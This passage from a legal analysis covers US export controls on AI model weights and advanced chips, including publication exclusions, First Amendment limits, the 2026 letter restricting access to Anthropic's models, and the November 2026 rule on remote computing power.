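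In Case C, too, publication takes the weights outside ECCN 4E091. If the company had kept its model closed, US controls might still have covered the weights, even though the chips were made in China. BIS presumes that advanced chips such as Huawei's Ascend series are subject to the EAR, and section 734.9(l) required only that the plant be subject to the EAR and fall under one of the listed entries. Weights trained in Shanghai on Huawei chips could therefore have needed a US licence to move from one Chinese company to another. BIS issued its Ascend guidance when it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, so it never applied the guidance and the rule together.

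### BIS's reasons and the objections

BIS first argued that because weights are so easy to copy, a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model and spread it around the world. BIS also saw the weights as the one part of a model that a hostile government could not reproduce without thousands of advanced chips.

BIS applied the same reasoning to weights trained abroad. It had found that many foreign developers trained, or planned to train, advanced models on chips made with US technology. A model trained in Sweden could help someone build a weapon as much as one trained in California. If the control had covered only models trained in the United States, a buyer refused by an American developer could have gone to a French one.

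This is a good argument for controlling the French model, but it does not show that the United States should be the one to do it. France and Sweden were on BIS's list of governments that had taken steps to prevent diversion. BIS trusted them to host the weights but kept for itself the decision on whether a French company could sell to India. The list also left out 17 of the 27 EU member states, so a French company would have needed a US licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to sell its weights to a Polish bank. BIS could reply that it had no other way to get a uniform standard quickly, because no ally had an equivalent control on weights.

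Industry objected to the rule as a whole, and the Federal Register lists 67 public comments on it. According to the law firm O'Melveny, BIS withdrew the rule citing industry concerns that it was suppressing innovation, impeding access to global markets and hampering US diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. Many of these complaints were about the limits on chip sales, which affected far more companies than the weights control did. BIS had tried to address the concern about markets in advance by not restricting API access and by exempting every model behind the frontier. This was enough for buyers that only wanted answers from a model, but it didn't help a hospital or bank that needed to keep its data in-house.

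The threshold could also miss dangerous models. BIS's own examples included a model trained on chemical or biological data, but such a model might need far fewer than 10^26 operations, and then ECCN 4E091 would not cover it. The exclusion for models weaker than the best published one relied on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A closed model could be mediocre on average and still be better than any open model at designing a pathogen, so BIS's argument that nobody would steal an inferior model fails if the thief wants it for that task.

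The floating threshold is harder to judge. It meant the control would weaken whenever foreign open-weight developers, including Chinese ones, caught up. But a fixed threshold would have been worse, because it would have stopped the French company from selling to the Indian bank while the bank could download a better Chinese model for free.

### From non-enforcement to removal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule later.

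The formal notice took 18 months, during which ECCN 4E091 and section 734.9(l) remained in the regulations and companies had only the announcement as a basis for ignoring them. Morrison Foerster notes that this left it unclear whether the parts of the rule that restated earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

BIS completed the rescission in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It removed the worldwide licence requirements and, as Morrison Foerster reports, ECCN 4E091 and several licence exceptions. BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule: an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for those chips.

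The November rule almost certainly removed Section 734.9(l) along with ECCN 4E091. BIS describes the rule as rescinding "the regulations implementing" the AI Diffusion Rule, which include that section, and Morrison Foerster does not list the section among the parts that BIS retained. The November rule also amends Part 734, which contained the section, although its other changes might have required that anyway. Even if the text of Section 734.9(l) remains in the regulations, it has no practical effect, because it applied only to items "specified in ECCN 4E091", and no item can now meet that description.

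BIS says that it never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so the rule's claim to require a licence for a French company's sale to an Indian bank was never tested. The November rule controls the supply of chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so it applies before a model exists. It does not replace the AI Diffusion Rule's classification for weights with a new one.

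However, BIS kept worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips, so the US-designed chips in the Swedish data centre can still be subject to the EAR. A future administration would need to restore only a classification and a short foreign direct product rule to control the weights trained on them.

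## Why published weights fall outside export control

BIS excluded open weights from ECCN 4E091, but a much older provision in the EAR already covered them. That provision removes published information and software from US export jurisdiction, regardless of what the file can do or who downloads it. It matters to the Chinese companies in Cases B and C, which both published their weights, and to any American company that does the same.

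### What counts as published

Section 734.3(b)(3) of the EAR excludes published information and software from the regulations, and section 734.7 defines "published". Under the August 2026 text of *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions open to anyone who wants one, public libraries, open conferences and posting on a public website. Whatever the publisher's nationality, the public must be able to get the file and be free to pass it on.

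Whether weights are "technology" or "software" is unsettled, but it doesn't matter once they are published, because BIS also excludes information that does not count as technology from export control.

The exclusion applies to each file separately. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide an AI system into parts, including data, source code, weights and system prompts, because a developer can release some and withhold others. A US company that posts its weights but keeps its training code private has published only the weights, so sending the code to a foreign partner is still an export.

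### Gates, licences and leaks

Many developers require people to fill in a form before downloading model weights. Suppose a US company's form asks for an email address and acceptance of a licence. The weights are published if everyone who completes the form gets the file and the licence lets them share it. A licence that forbids sharing leaves the weights unpublished, even if a million people have downloaded them. A licence that allows sharing only on the same terms is harder to classify. Read literally, that condition is a restriction, but common open-source software licences contain similar terms, and exporters have long treated that software as published. A limit on who may receive the file is probably a more serious obstacle to publication.

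Some licences exclude particular users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, a family of models released in 2024, withheld rights to the image-reading versions from people and companies based in the European Union. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found that the licence also departed from the Open Source Definition, a widely used standard for software licences, partly because users could not see the training data. The EAR's test for publication is less strict than that standard. A licence can restrict what people do with a file and still let them pass it on, so weights probably still count as published if the licence bars some companies from using them, but probably not if it bars users from supplying the file to those companies. A developer that forbids its users to pass the weights to the Chinese military may therefore keep them subject to the EAR, while weights released without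 that restriction fall outside the rules.

Copyright may not protect weights. If it does not, someone who never accepted the licence might be free to ignore it, and it is unclear whether BIS would count a restriction that nobody can enforce.

A release to registered researchers usually falls outside the definition of "published", because the developer chooses the recipients and forbids them to share. The definition used before 2016 might have covered such a release, since it included general distribution to a community of interested people, such as the members of a scientific discipline. The current definition covers sending a manuscript, dataset or "some other representation of knowledge" to researchers doing fundamental research, if the sender intends it to become public once accepted for publication. A laboratory could try to rely on this provision if it sends weights to outside testers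 a month before an open release, but not if it plans to keep the model within a vetted group.

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes reserving the riskiest models for vetted researchers and leaving the rest open. But a US developer that sends a dangerous model to a vetted researcher in Toronto exports an item subject to the EAR, while a developer that posts the same model publicly does not. The export to Toronto may not need a licence today, but BIS has jurisdiction and could require one.

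Leaked weights are the most doubtful case. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Under the regulation, a file's status depends on whether it is available to the public, and the text does not specify who has to make it available, so a leaked file arguably counts as published. BIS could answer that a thief cannot lift restrictions that the owner still asserts. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the first reading some support. Under that answer, a scientist who published without the clearance required by an Energy Department grant might face penalties under other laws, but the transaction would still not be subject to the EAR. The comparison is imperfect because a leaker, unlike the scientist, is publishing someone else's property.

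### Publishing a file and controlling it afterwards

The legal question of whether a developer needs permission to publish weights is easy to confuse with the question of whether the government can control the file once it is public.

Under the present rules, a developer generally needs no permission to publish weights. Under the answer about the Energy Department grant, the act of publishing is outside the EAR, as is the finished paper. This position is less secure for a US company that has received an is-informed letter like the one BIS sent Anthropic in June. BIS could argue that unpublished weights in the United States are subject to the EAR until they are released, so uploading them is an unlicensed export. The company could reply that public release is outside the regulations and that a letter cannot extend them. No court has decided whether the upload would need a license.

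Once the file is public, anyone may copy it to any country, or give it to a company on the Entity List, without a licence. Other rules may still restrict what Americans do to help that company. If an American company trains the published weights further and keeps the result private, the exclusion does not cover the new file, which is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States.

In Case B, with section 734.9(l) gone, the weights were probably never subject to the EAR, so the Chinese company was free to publish them. The publication exclusion is only a second reason that the published weights fall outside the EAR. The same conclusions apply to Case C.

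The exclusion matters more for copies of these models in the United States. Without it, BIS could require an American website hosting the weights from Case C to get a licence before a user in Brazil downloaded them. The same user could download an identical copy from a Chinese site, and US export law would not obviously apply to that transfer.

### What BIS could change by regulation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to make this exclusion and can revise it. Part 734 expressly describes how far the government has used its authority over exports, not the full extent of that authority. The current definition of "published" dates from 2016, when BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* replaced the previous one.

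BIS has also made two exceptions to the exclusion for published material. The first is encryption software, which remains subject to the EAR even when published unless it meets special conditions. This exception dates back to at least 2001, when the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) stated that its answers about publication did not apply to encryption software transferred from the State Department's munitions list. The second, added in 2020, covers files posted online that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun or its frame.

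The gun exception is the closer model for weights because it covers files that a machine runs, but not the books and articles that explain how guns work. BIS could add a similar paragraph for weights above some measure of capability, and ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to invite public comment first. An American developer would then need a licence to post such weights. BIS would also need a foreign direct product rule to cover the originals in Cases B and C.

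Controlling published weights would also move US policy further from its partners' policies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on export controls of this kind, exempts technology and software in the public domain. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says that how such standards apply to AI models is open to interpretation. Allies might therefore not follow a US reading that excludes published weights from the exemption.

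### The encryption cases

If BIS did require a licence to publish weights, it would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts presume that prior restraints, which are rules that make people get permission before they speak, are unconstitutional. The nearest precedents are two disputes from the 1990s over encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. As Lawfare recounts in an article on model weights, the State Department refused to let him share either the source code or the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. After the government moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, he won again under the EAR. In 1999 a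 Ninth Circuit panel agreed with him, 2–1. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that an application could wait indefinitely, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The panel confined its ruling to source code and said it was not deciding whether all software is speech. The full court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the case ended without a binding appeal ruling.

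Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court did not strike down the export rules, which had since been relaxed, but sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new version. It also said that what the code can do matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The decision is still binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

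Neither case decided whether the government may require a license to publish a file that people run but do not read. The Fifth Circuit came close in 2016, when Defense Distributed challenged State Department controls on posting gun files. The court refused to suspend the controls while the case continued because it gave more weight to national security. It did not decide whether the controls violated the First Amendment.

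### Whether weights are speech

The encryption rulings depended on people being able to read source code. The same Lawfare article argues that weights are more like machinery than writing, because a programmer can learn Bernstein's method by reading his program but can learn almost nothing from 500 billion numbers until a computer runs them.

The case for protection relies more on the model's outputs and the choices made in developing it. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI outputs are protected because Americans have a right to receive information and because developers exercise editorial control when they select training data and set a model's objectives. The weights result from those choices, so the argument could extend to them. Another article in Lawfare argues that rules aimed at language models warrant strict scrutiny, the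 hardest test for a law to pass. The law professor Peter Salib argues that outputs are not protected, because no protected speaker is communicating through them. He still thinks the First Amendment offers some protection when the government regulates the tools people use to speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

Salib's comparison seems to fit weights better. Researchers study and exchange weights to learn how models work, which resembles the exchange of ideas in *Junger*, but most people download weights to use them. A court could therefore give weights some protection and still uphold a narrow rule about what a model can do, such as one on models that help people design pathogens. A rule against models that express particular political opinions would be much harder to defend.

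Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. He argues that any licensing regime should have First Amendment protections regardless, which would let lawmakers act before the question is settled. Under the Supreme Court's decisions on licensing speech, such protections normally include clear criteria, a short deadline for decisions, prompt court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

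BIS's ordinary licensing system would not meet that standard. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, although a constitutional claim remains possible. BIS can also presume denial for a whole class of applications, as it did for most foreign buyers under ECCN 4E091, which leaves the applicant to argue for an exception.

Leaving these protections out of a licensing regime is risky because a court might strike the regime down. A developer could then publish a model the same day, and a successful appeal could not undo the release. Including them has drawbacks too. The government might give up power it could have kept, and the protections could be hard to apply, because officials might need months to test a powerful model and their best evidence might be secret.

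### Foreign publishers and American readers

A Chinese company that publishes from Shanghai has a weaker constitutional position than an American one. The Supreme Court held in 2020, in a case about foreign affiliates of American aid groups, that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The companies in Cases B and C therefore could not rely on the First Amendment to challenge a US restriction on their publishing.

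Americans who want to download the weights could bring their own challenge. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold relies on this line of cases when he argues that Americans may encounter ideas regardless of their source. The argument works only if a court treats a weights file as information, or at least as a means of getting it.

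The EAR control exports, so a ban on downloading Chinese models would need another legal authority. Just Security reports that Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would have banned imports and exports of AI models, including open ones, between the United States and China. The government would probably defend such a ban by citing the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. But that decision was based on the risk that China would collect data from 170 million American users. People who run downloaded weights on their own computers need not send data to anyone, so the government would need a different justification, such as hidden faults in the model. Congress has also limited the President's power under sanctions law to block informational materials.

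### Control before publication

If the government can do little about published weights, it has to act before they are published or control something else. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The last chokepoint for the weights themselves is just before release. Earlier ones include the supply of chips, the rental of computing power and any transfer of the weights while they are still private.

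The United States can act at more of these points for some of the example models than for others. It could act at every stage against a developer in California. In Case B, it can restrict the chips and the Malaysian data centre but has little power over the decision to publish. In Case C, even the chips are Chinese, and the Chinese government is best placed to stop the release. Uren (2026) reported in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that China was apparently considering export restrictions on its own AI technology, including open weights.

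*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for acting early because publication is irreversible. Even so, dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues that the government should block a release only on extraordinary evidence, and only when product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. This standard is sensible for a single model with a demonstrated ability, such as designing pathogens. It would rule out requiring a licence for every model above a certain size, since size alone is weak evidence of danger.

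Export licensing is also poorly suited to judging a public release, because a licence decision depends on who will receive the item and an open release goes to everybody. Just Security points out that developers would have to check each user's identity to apply a licence requirement, which would end open access. Foreign users could still get the file through theft or intermediaries, and the control would do little about misuse inside the United States.

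Even if developers lose control of published weights, as Khawam assumes, others may keep some. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for dropping export controls that miss their aims and recognises that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. A one-terabyte model needs several data-centre chips to run at a useful speed, so many users rent access from a hosting company, which can refuse suspicious customers long after the weights are public. This would stop some people who lack their own hardware, though not a well-funded group that has it.

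The most common objection is that restricting American open weights would send users to foreign ones. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that they would turn to Chinese models, and an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. The best evidence comes from June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos worldwide because it could not sort its users by nationality. According to Lawfare, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day under a licence with very few conditions, and advertised access without borders. Users therefore had a foreign alternative they could download immediately, which weakens any control that applies only to American developers. However, the release does not show how many customers switched, and Z.ai must have trained the model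 before the withdrawal, so the withdrawal did not create this competitor. The evidence is also indirect, because Anthropic's models were closed.

The Trump administration has so far left American open weights alone. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that they were exempt from the administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits such as lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models is a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. A mandatory review before release would cover misuse by Americans as well as foreigners, but it would raise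 the same First Amendment questions if officials could use it to stop publication.

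## Whether remote access to a model or to chips counts as an export

Before a developer publishes its weights, a government can still act on the computing power used to train them. Export law is hard to apply when the developer rents that power, because a customer who rents time on a chip never takes delivery of it. Similarly, a customer who queries a closed model through an API never receives the weights. For 17 years, BIS's position was that neither customer had received an export. The US government departed from that position in 2026, for models in June and for chips in November.

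### The cloud computing opinions

According to a summary by DeButts (2014), BIS (2009) concluded in an advisory opinion that letting customers store data or run programs on a provider's machines is not itself subject to the EAR, as long as the provider does not export controlled software or technology. If an engineer in Brazil uploads data to a server in Virginia, which runs a simulation and returns the result, the provider has exported nothing of its own. But if the provider also sends the engineer a controlled program to install, it has exported that program.

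In a second opinion, in January 2011, BIS reasoned that a provider does not export the data its customers choose to send abroad, so it needs no deemed export licence when a foreign administrator on its staff can see that data.

The third opinion is the closest to how people use AI models today. BIS (2014) considered an online store whose customers use an application in the cloud without downloading it, and again found no export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, this position holds only if the foreign user cannot download the software or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

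A model behind an API seems to fit, because the weights stay on the developer's server. But the text it returns could itself be controlled technology. If a model writes out a controlled process for making chips, sending that answer abroad might be an export under the ordinary rules, whether or not access to the model is one. The three opinions do not settle that point.

Companies built international businesses on these opinions, and BIS still listed the 2014 one on its website in May 2026. The opinions also left a large gap in the chip controls, because a Chinese company that could not buy 10,000 advanced chips for a data centre in Shanghai could rent the same chips in Malaysia.

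The Remote Access Security Act, which was still pending in Congress on 30 June 2026, would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS needs more authority. It is weak evidence of that, since legislators also propose bills to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have.

### The letter to Anthropic

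Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the is-informed letter about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, another US company had warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Users could then have the models find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign engineers on its own staff in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, the same day.

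Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on "emerging" or "foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. The same section provides for an interagency process to identify those technologies, with a period for public comment. A challenger could argue that the department can place interim controls only on technologies already identified through that process.

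The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. A model that can write exploits would interest such services, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports BIS's concern. But the letter applied to every foreign person, including users in Canada and Japan. BIS could reply that a control limited to Chinese and Russian users would be easy to evade, because anyone with an account can pass access to others. Even so, Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence worldwide.

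Both grounds depend on the claim that giving someone access to a model is a "release" of technology. But a release has to reveal the technology, and a person who reads a chatbot's answers learns almost nothing about its weights. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was worried about these models' dangerous outputs rather than claiming jurisdiction over AI models in general. That reading is easier to defend, but it supports controlling particular outputs better than it supports controlling all access.

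On 26 June Lutnick eased the requirement for Mythos 5 with a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The exemption did not mention Fable 5. That day another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, so officials obtained a similar result without a licence requirement. The Commerce Department lifted the requirement on Anthropic on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

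By then the government was facing a lawsuit from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's authority under the statute. This argument matters because ECRA blocks most ordinary challenges to BIS's decisions. Courts sometimes hear claims that an agency acted entirely outside its powers, but these seldom succeed.

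The suit was still pending on 30 June, when the government withdrew the requirement Legion was challenging. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so the government had a reason to seek dismissal. But a defendant cannot normally end a case just by stopping something it remains free to start again, which gave Legion a reasonable answer. The Commerce Department could still send a similar letter to any US developer.

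### Whether the same theory covers a foreign model

Suppose the Commerce Department sent such a letter to the French company in Case A, forbidding it to give Indian customers access to its model. Section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR, and weights trained and stored in Sweden probably are not. Treating access as an export would not change this, because it would extend licence requirements to more activities involving controlled items without bringing any new item under US control.

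The position changes if the French company keeps a copy of the weights on servers in Virginia, perhaps to give its American customers faster answers. That copy is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, so the theory behind the June letter would cover it fully. BIS could write to the French company or to the American cloud provider that runs the servers. In principle, the company might then need a licence before its own engineers in Paris could query the model. It could avoid this by moving the copy to Ireland, so frequent use of the theory would give foreign developers a reason to keep their models off American servers.

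The theory has even less effect in Cases B and C, the two Chinese models with published weights. An American hosting company might sell access to an unmodified copy. The published file is outside the EAR even on a server in Virginia, and it would be strange if the host needed a licence to answer questions with a file it could lawfully send to the same customer. A letter could cover access only to a version that the host had trained further and kept private. The Canadian company in Case D, by contrast, can sell access to its private weights from a server in Toronto without US permission.

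The theory would matter far more if BIS again claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made weights. The AI Diffusion Rule did so in 2025 but did not restrict API access. If BIS revived a version of that rule and combined it with the June theory, it could require a US licence for each foreign customer that queried a model in Sweden. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could create a classification for models in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items that the control list does not yet cover. Developers would then know which models concerned the government. BIS would still need a foreign direct product rule to apply the classification to a model trained abroad.

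### Licensing the chips behind the service

The November rule instead controls the supply of the chips, without classifying renting out computing power as an export. New section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence if the supplier knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Since the licence requirement applies to a physical item over which BIS already claims worldwide jurisdiction, BIS can impose it without the Remote Access Security Act.

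BIS had tried a smaller version of this idea in January, for individual chip licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required applicants to guard against unauthorised remote access and list the remote users they expected. Section 744.24 applies whether or not the sale would otherwise have needed a licence.

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

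Section 744.24 covers advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package with such chips. The rule applies wherever in the world the data centre is, even if the access is indirect. A Chinese developer could not avoid it just by renting through a Singaporean reseller if the supplier knew who the real customer was. Under the EAR, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a supplier that ignores obvious signs may still be liable.

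The rule applies above 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", or TPP. Morrison Foerster explains that this total can come from a single data centre or from "linked data centers", meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a company has one site in Johor and another in Jakarta, each providing 8,000,000 TPP to a Beijing developer. Neither site reaches the threshold alone, but if they are linked, they provide 16,000,000 TPP together and the rule applies.

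This makes it hard to split one large training run between sites, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and that connection would probably count as linking the sites. It is less of an obstacle for a developer running unrelated experiments in several places. It could also apply to a large cloud company whose data centres all belong to one network, even if its Chinese customers use only a small part of each. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

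A data centre can also come under the rule after its chips arrive. A Malaysian operator might buy 5,000 chips for local universities and rent them to a Chinese company a year later. The chips have not moved, but the EAR treat the new use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence beforehand. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

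The de minimis rule does not help a supplier that puts a few American chips into a mostly foreign machine if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a threat to national security than other AI. The exception spares online shops and social media companies, some of which use enormous numbers of chips. It also makes the operator responsible for knowing what its customer is running, because the same chips can be switched from ranking videos to training a language model, which would be a change of use.

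BIS will consider licence applications case by case. This is milder than the policy for ECCN 4E091, under which BIS normally intended to refuse, so a Chinese bank or carmaker that wants computing power for ordinary business could get a licence. But operators will have little idea what to expect until BIS has decided some applications.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

BIS introduced total processing performance in October 2023 to compare chips that work at different levels of precision. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If the chip supports several levels of precision, the highest result counts.

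The most powerful version of the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Using 8-bit operations gives almost the same TPP, because the chip does them about twice as fast. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives a limit of about 760 chips. For the newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is about 330.

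Chips do not run at their peak speed during training, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. A developer that achieved 40 per cent of the peak would get about 3×10^17 operations a second from 760 H100s:

760 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17

There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so a training run of that length would total about 2.3×10^24 operations.

| H100 chips | Multiple of the threshold | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
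|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 1 | 2.3×10^24 | About 10½ years |
| 7,600 | 10 | 2.3×10^25 | About 13 months |
| 76,000 | 100 | 2.3×10^26 | About 39 days |

A Chinese developer that stayed just under the threshold would need more than 20 years to train a model as large as the one in Case A, which is too long to be useful. BIS says it wants to deny Chinese companies enough computing power to train or run advanced models, and the threshold does that by a wide margin for training at the frontier.

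The rule still permits a lot of training. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, 2.3×10^24 operations are enough to train a model with 30 billion weights on about 13 trillion tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed and slower connections. It would take 760 chips about five months to do the same training. The rule counts computing power, not hours, so the developer could keep renting. It could also start from a published model and use all its operations for further training, which would produce a much more capable model than starting from scratch.

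A lower threshold would cover more of this work, but also many more customers. A few hundred chips is an ordinary order for a large company, and operators would have to investigate who owns each of these customers. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites before the public comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

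Many data centres outside China were already renting out more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. Those that want to continue must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or they will "face future export restrictions".

That penalty is odd, because BIS would normally say that continuing without a licence violates the EAR. One explanation is that an operator that already has the chips and keeps serving the same customer may not be exporting or transferring anything, so there may be no new transaction to license. The threat would still worry an operator that expects to buy more American chips, as most do, but it would matter much less to one that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out.

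BIS also made claims about whether earlier deployments of this kind were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". The argument probably depends on whom the chips were for. BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that since 17 November 2023 exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies operate. The guidance clearly covers a Chinese company's subsidiary that buys chips in Singapore, but it is less clear whether it covers a Malaysian company that buys chips and rents them to a Chinese one.

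Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 chips in 2024 and rented them all to a developer in Beijing. If the chips were for the developer, the exporter needed a licence and may have violated the EAR by not getting one. General Prohibition Ten could then apply to anyone who knowingly services or uses the chips. If the chips were for the Malaysian company, which sold the developer a service, the 2009 opinion applied and no one violated the EAR.

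The second reading is better supported for an ordinary cloud business. According to Wiley's alert, US export controls did not bar data centres from offering this kind of remote access before November 2026, and BIS would hardly have needed a new section if its old rules already covered it. BIS calls the section "a logical extension of existing controls", which implies that the existing controls did not reach this far. But BIS has a stronger case where an operator ordered the chips to fill a contract with one Chinese customer, built the data centre to that customer's design and never offered the machines to anyone else, because such a rental looks much like a purchase.

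BIS said in its May guidance that, until further notice, "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise comply with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance. As Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, BIS did not define a bona fide operator, so an operator that relied on this in June could not be sure that it qualified. By November it also had a new deadline to meet.

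### Applying the rule to Case B

In Case B, the chips that the Chinese company rents in Malaysia are subject to the EAR if they are advanced enough to be on the control list. Whether section 744.24 applies then depends on how many chips the company rents and what their suppliers know.

If the model takes 2×10^26 operations to train, like the one in Case A, the company would need about 65,000 H100s to train it in 90 days, or about 86 times the threshold. A supplier that knew of the plan would need a licence to ship the chips. If the data centre already had the chips and had been serving other customers, the operator would need a licence to switch them to the Chinese company. If it was already serving the Chinese company on 19 November, it has until 17 February 2027. Shipments to Malaysia now face a separate licence requirement, unless the buyer qualifies as American.

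If the Chinese company is training a much smaller model on 700 H100s, section 744.24 does not apply, unless the company also uses chips at linked sites that take the total over the threshold.

Suppose the operator ignores the rule and the company finishes its model without anyone obtaining a licence. BIS could penalise the operator, and perhaps the Chinese company too, for using chips that it knew were involved in a violation. But a violation in supplying the chips does not make the weights subject to the EAR. The company can still publish them, and a hospital in Brazil that downloads them does not violate section 744.24, because the rule can prevent or delay the making of a model but does not restrict its distribution afterwards.

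The same is true when the Chinese company runs the finished model. Section 744.24 covers computing power for any purpose, so the company's data centre might need a licence if the company sells large-scale access to the model from Malaysia. A Malaysian company that downloads the published weights and sells access itself is not providing computing power to a Chinese company. The model may therefore still spread, with the Chinese company losing the revenue from selling access.

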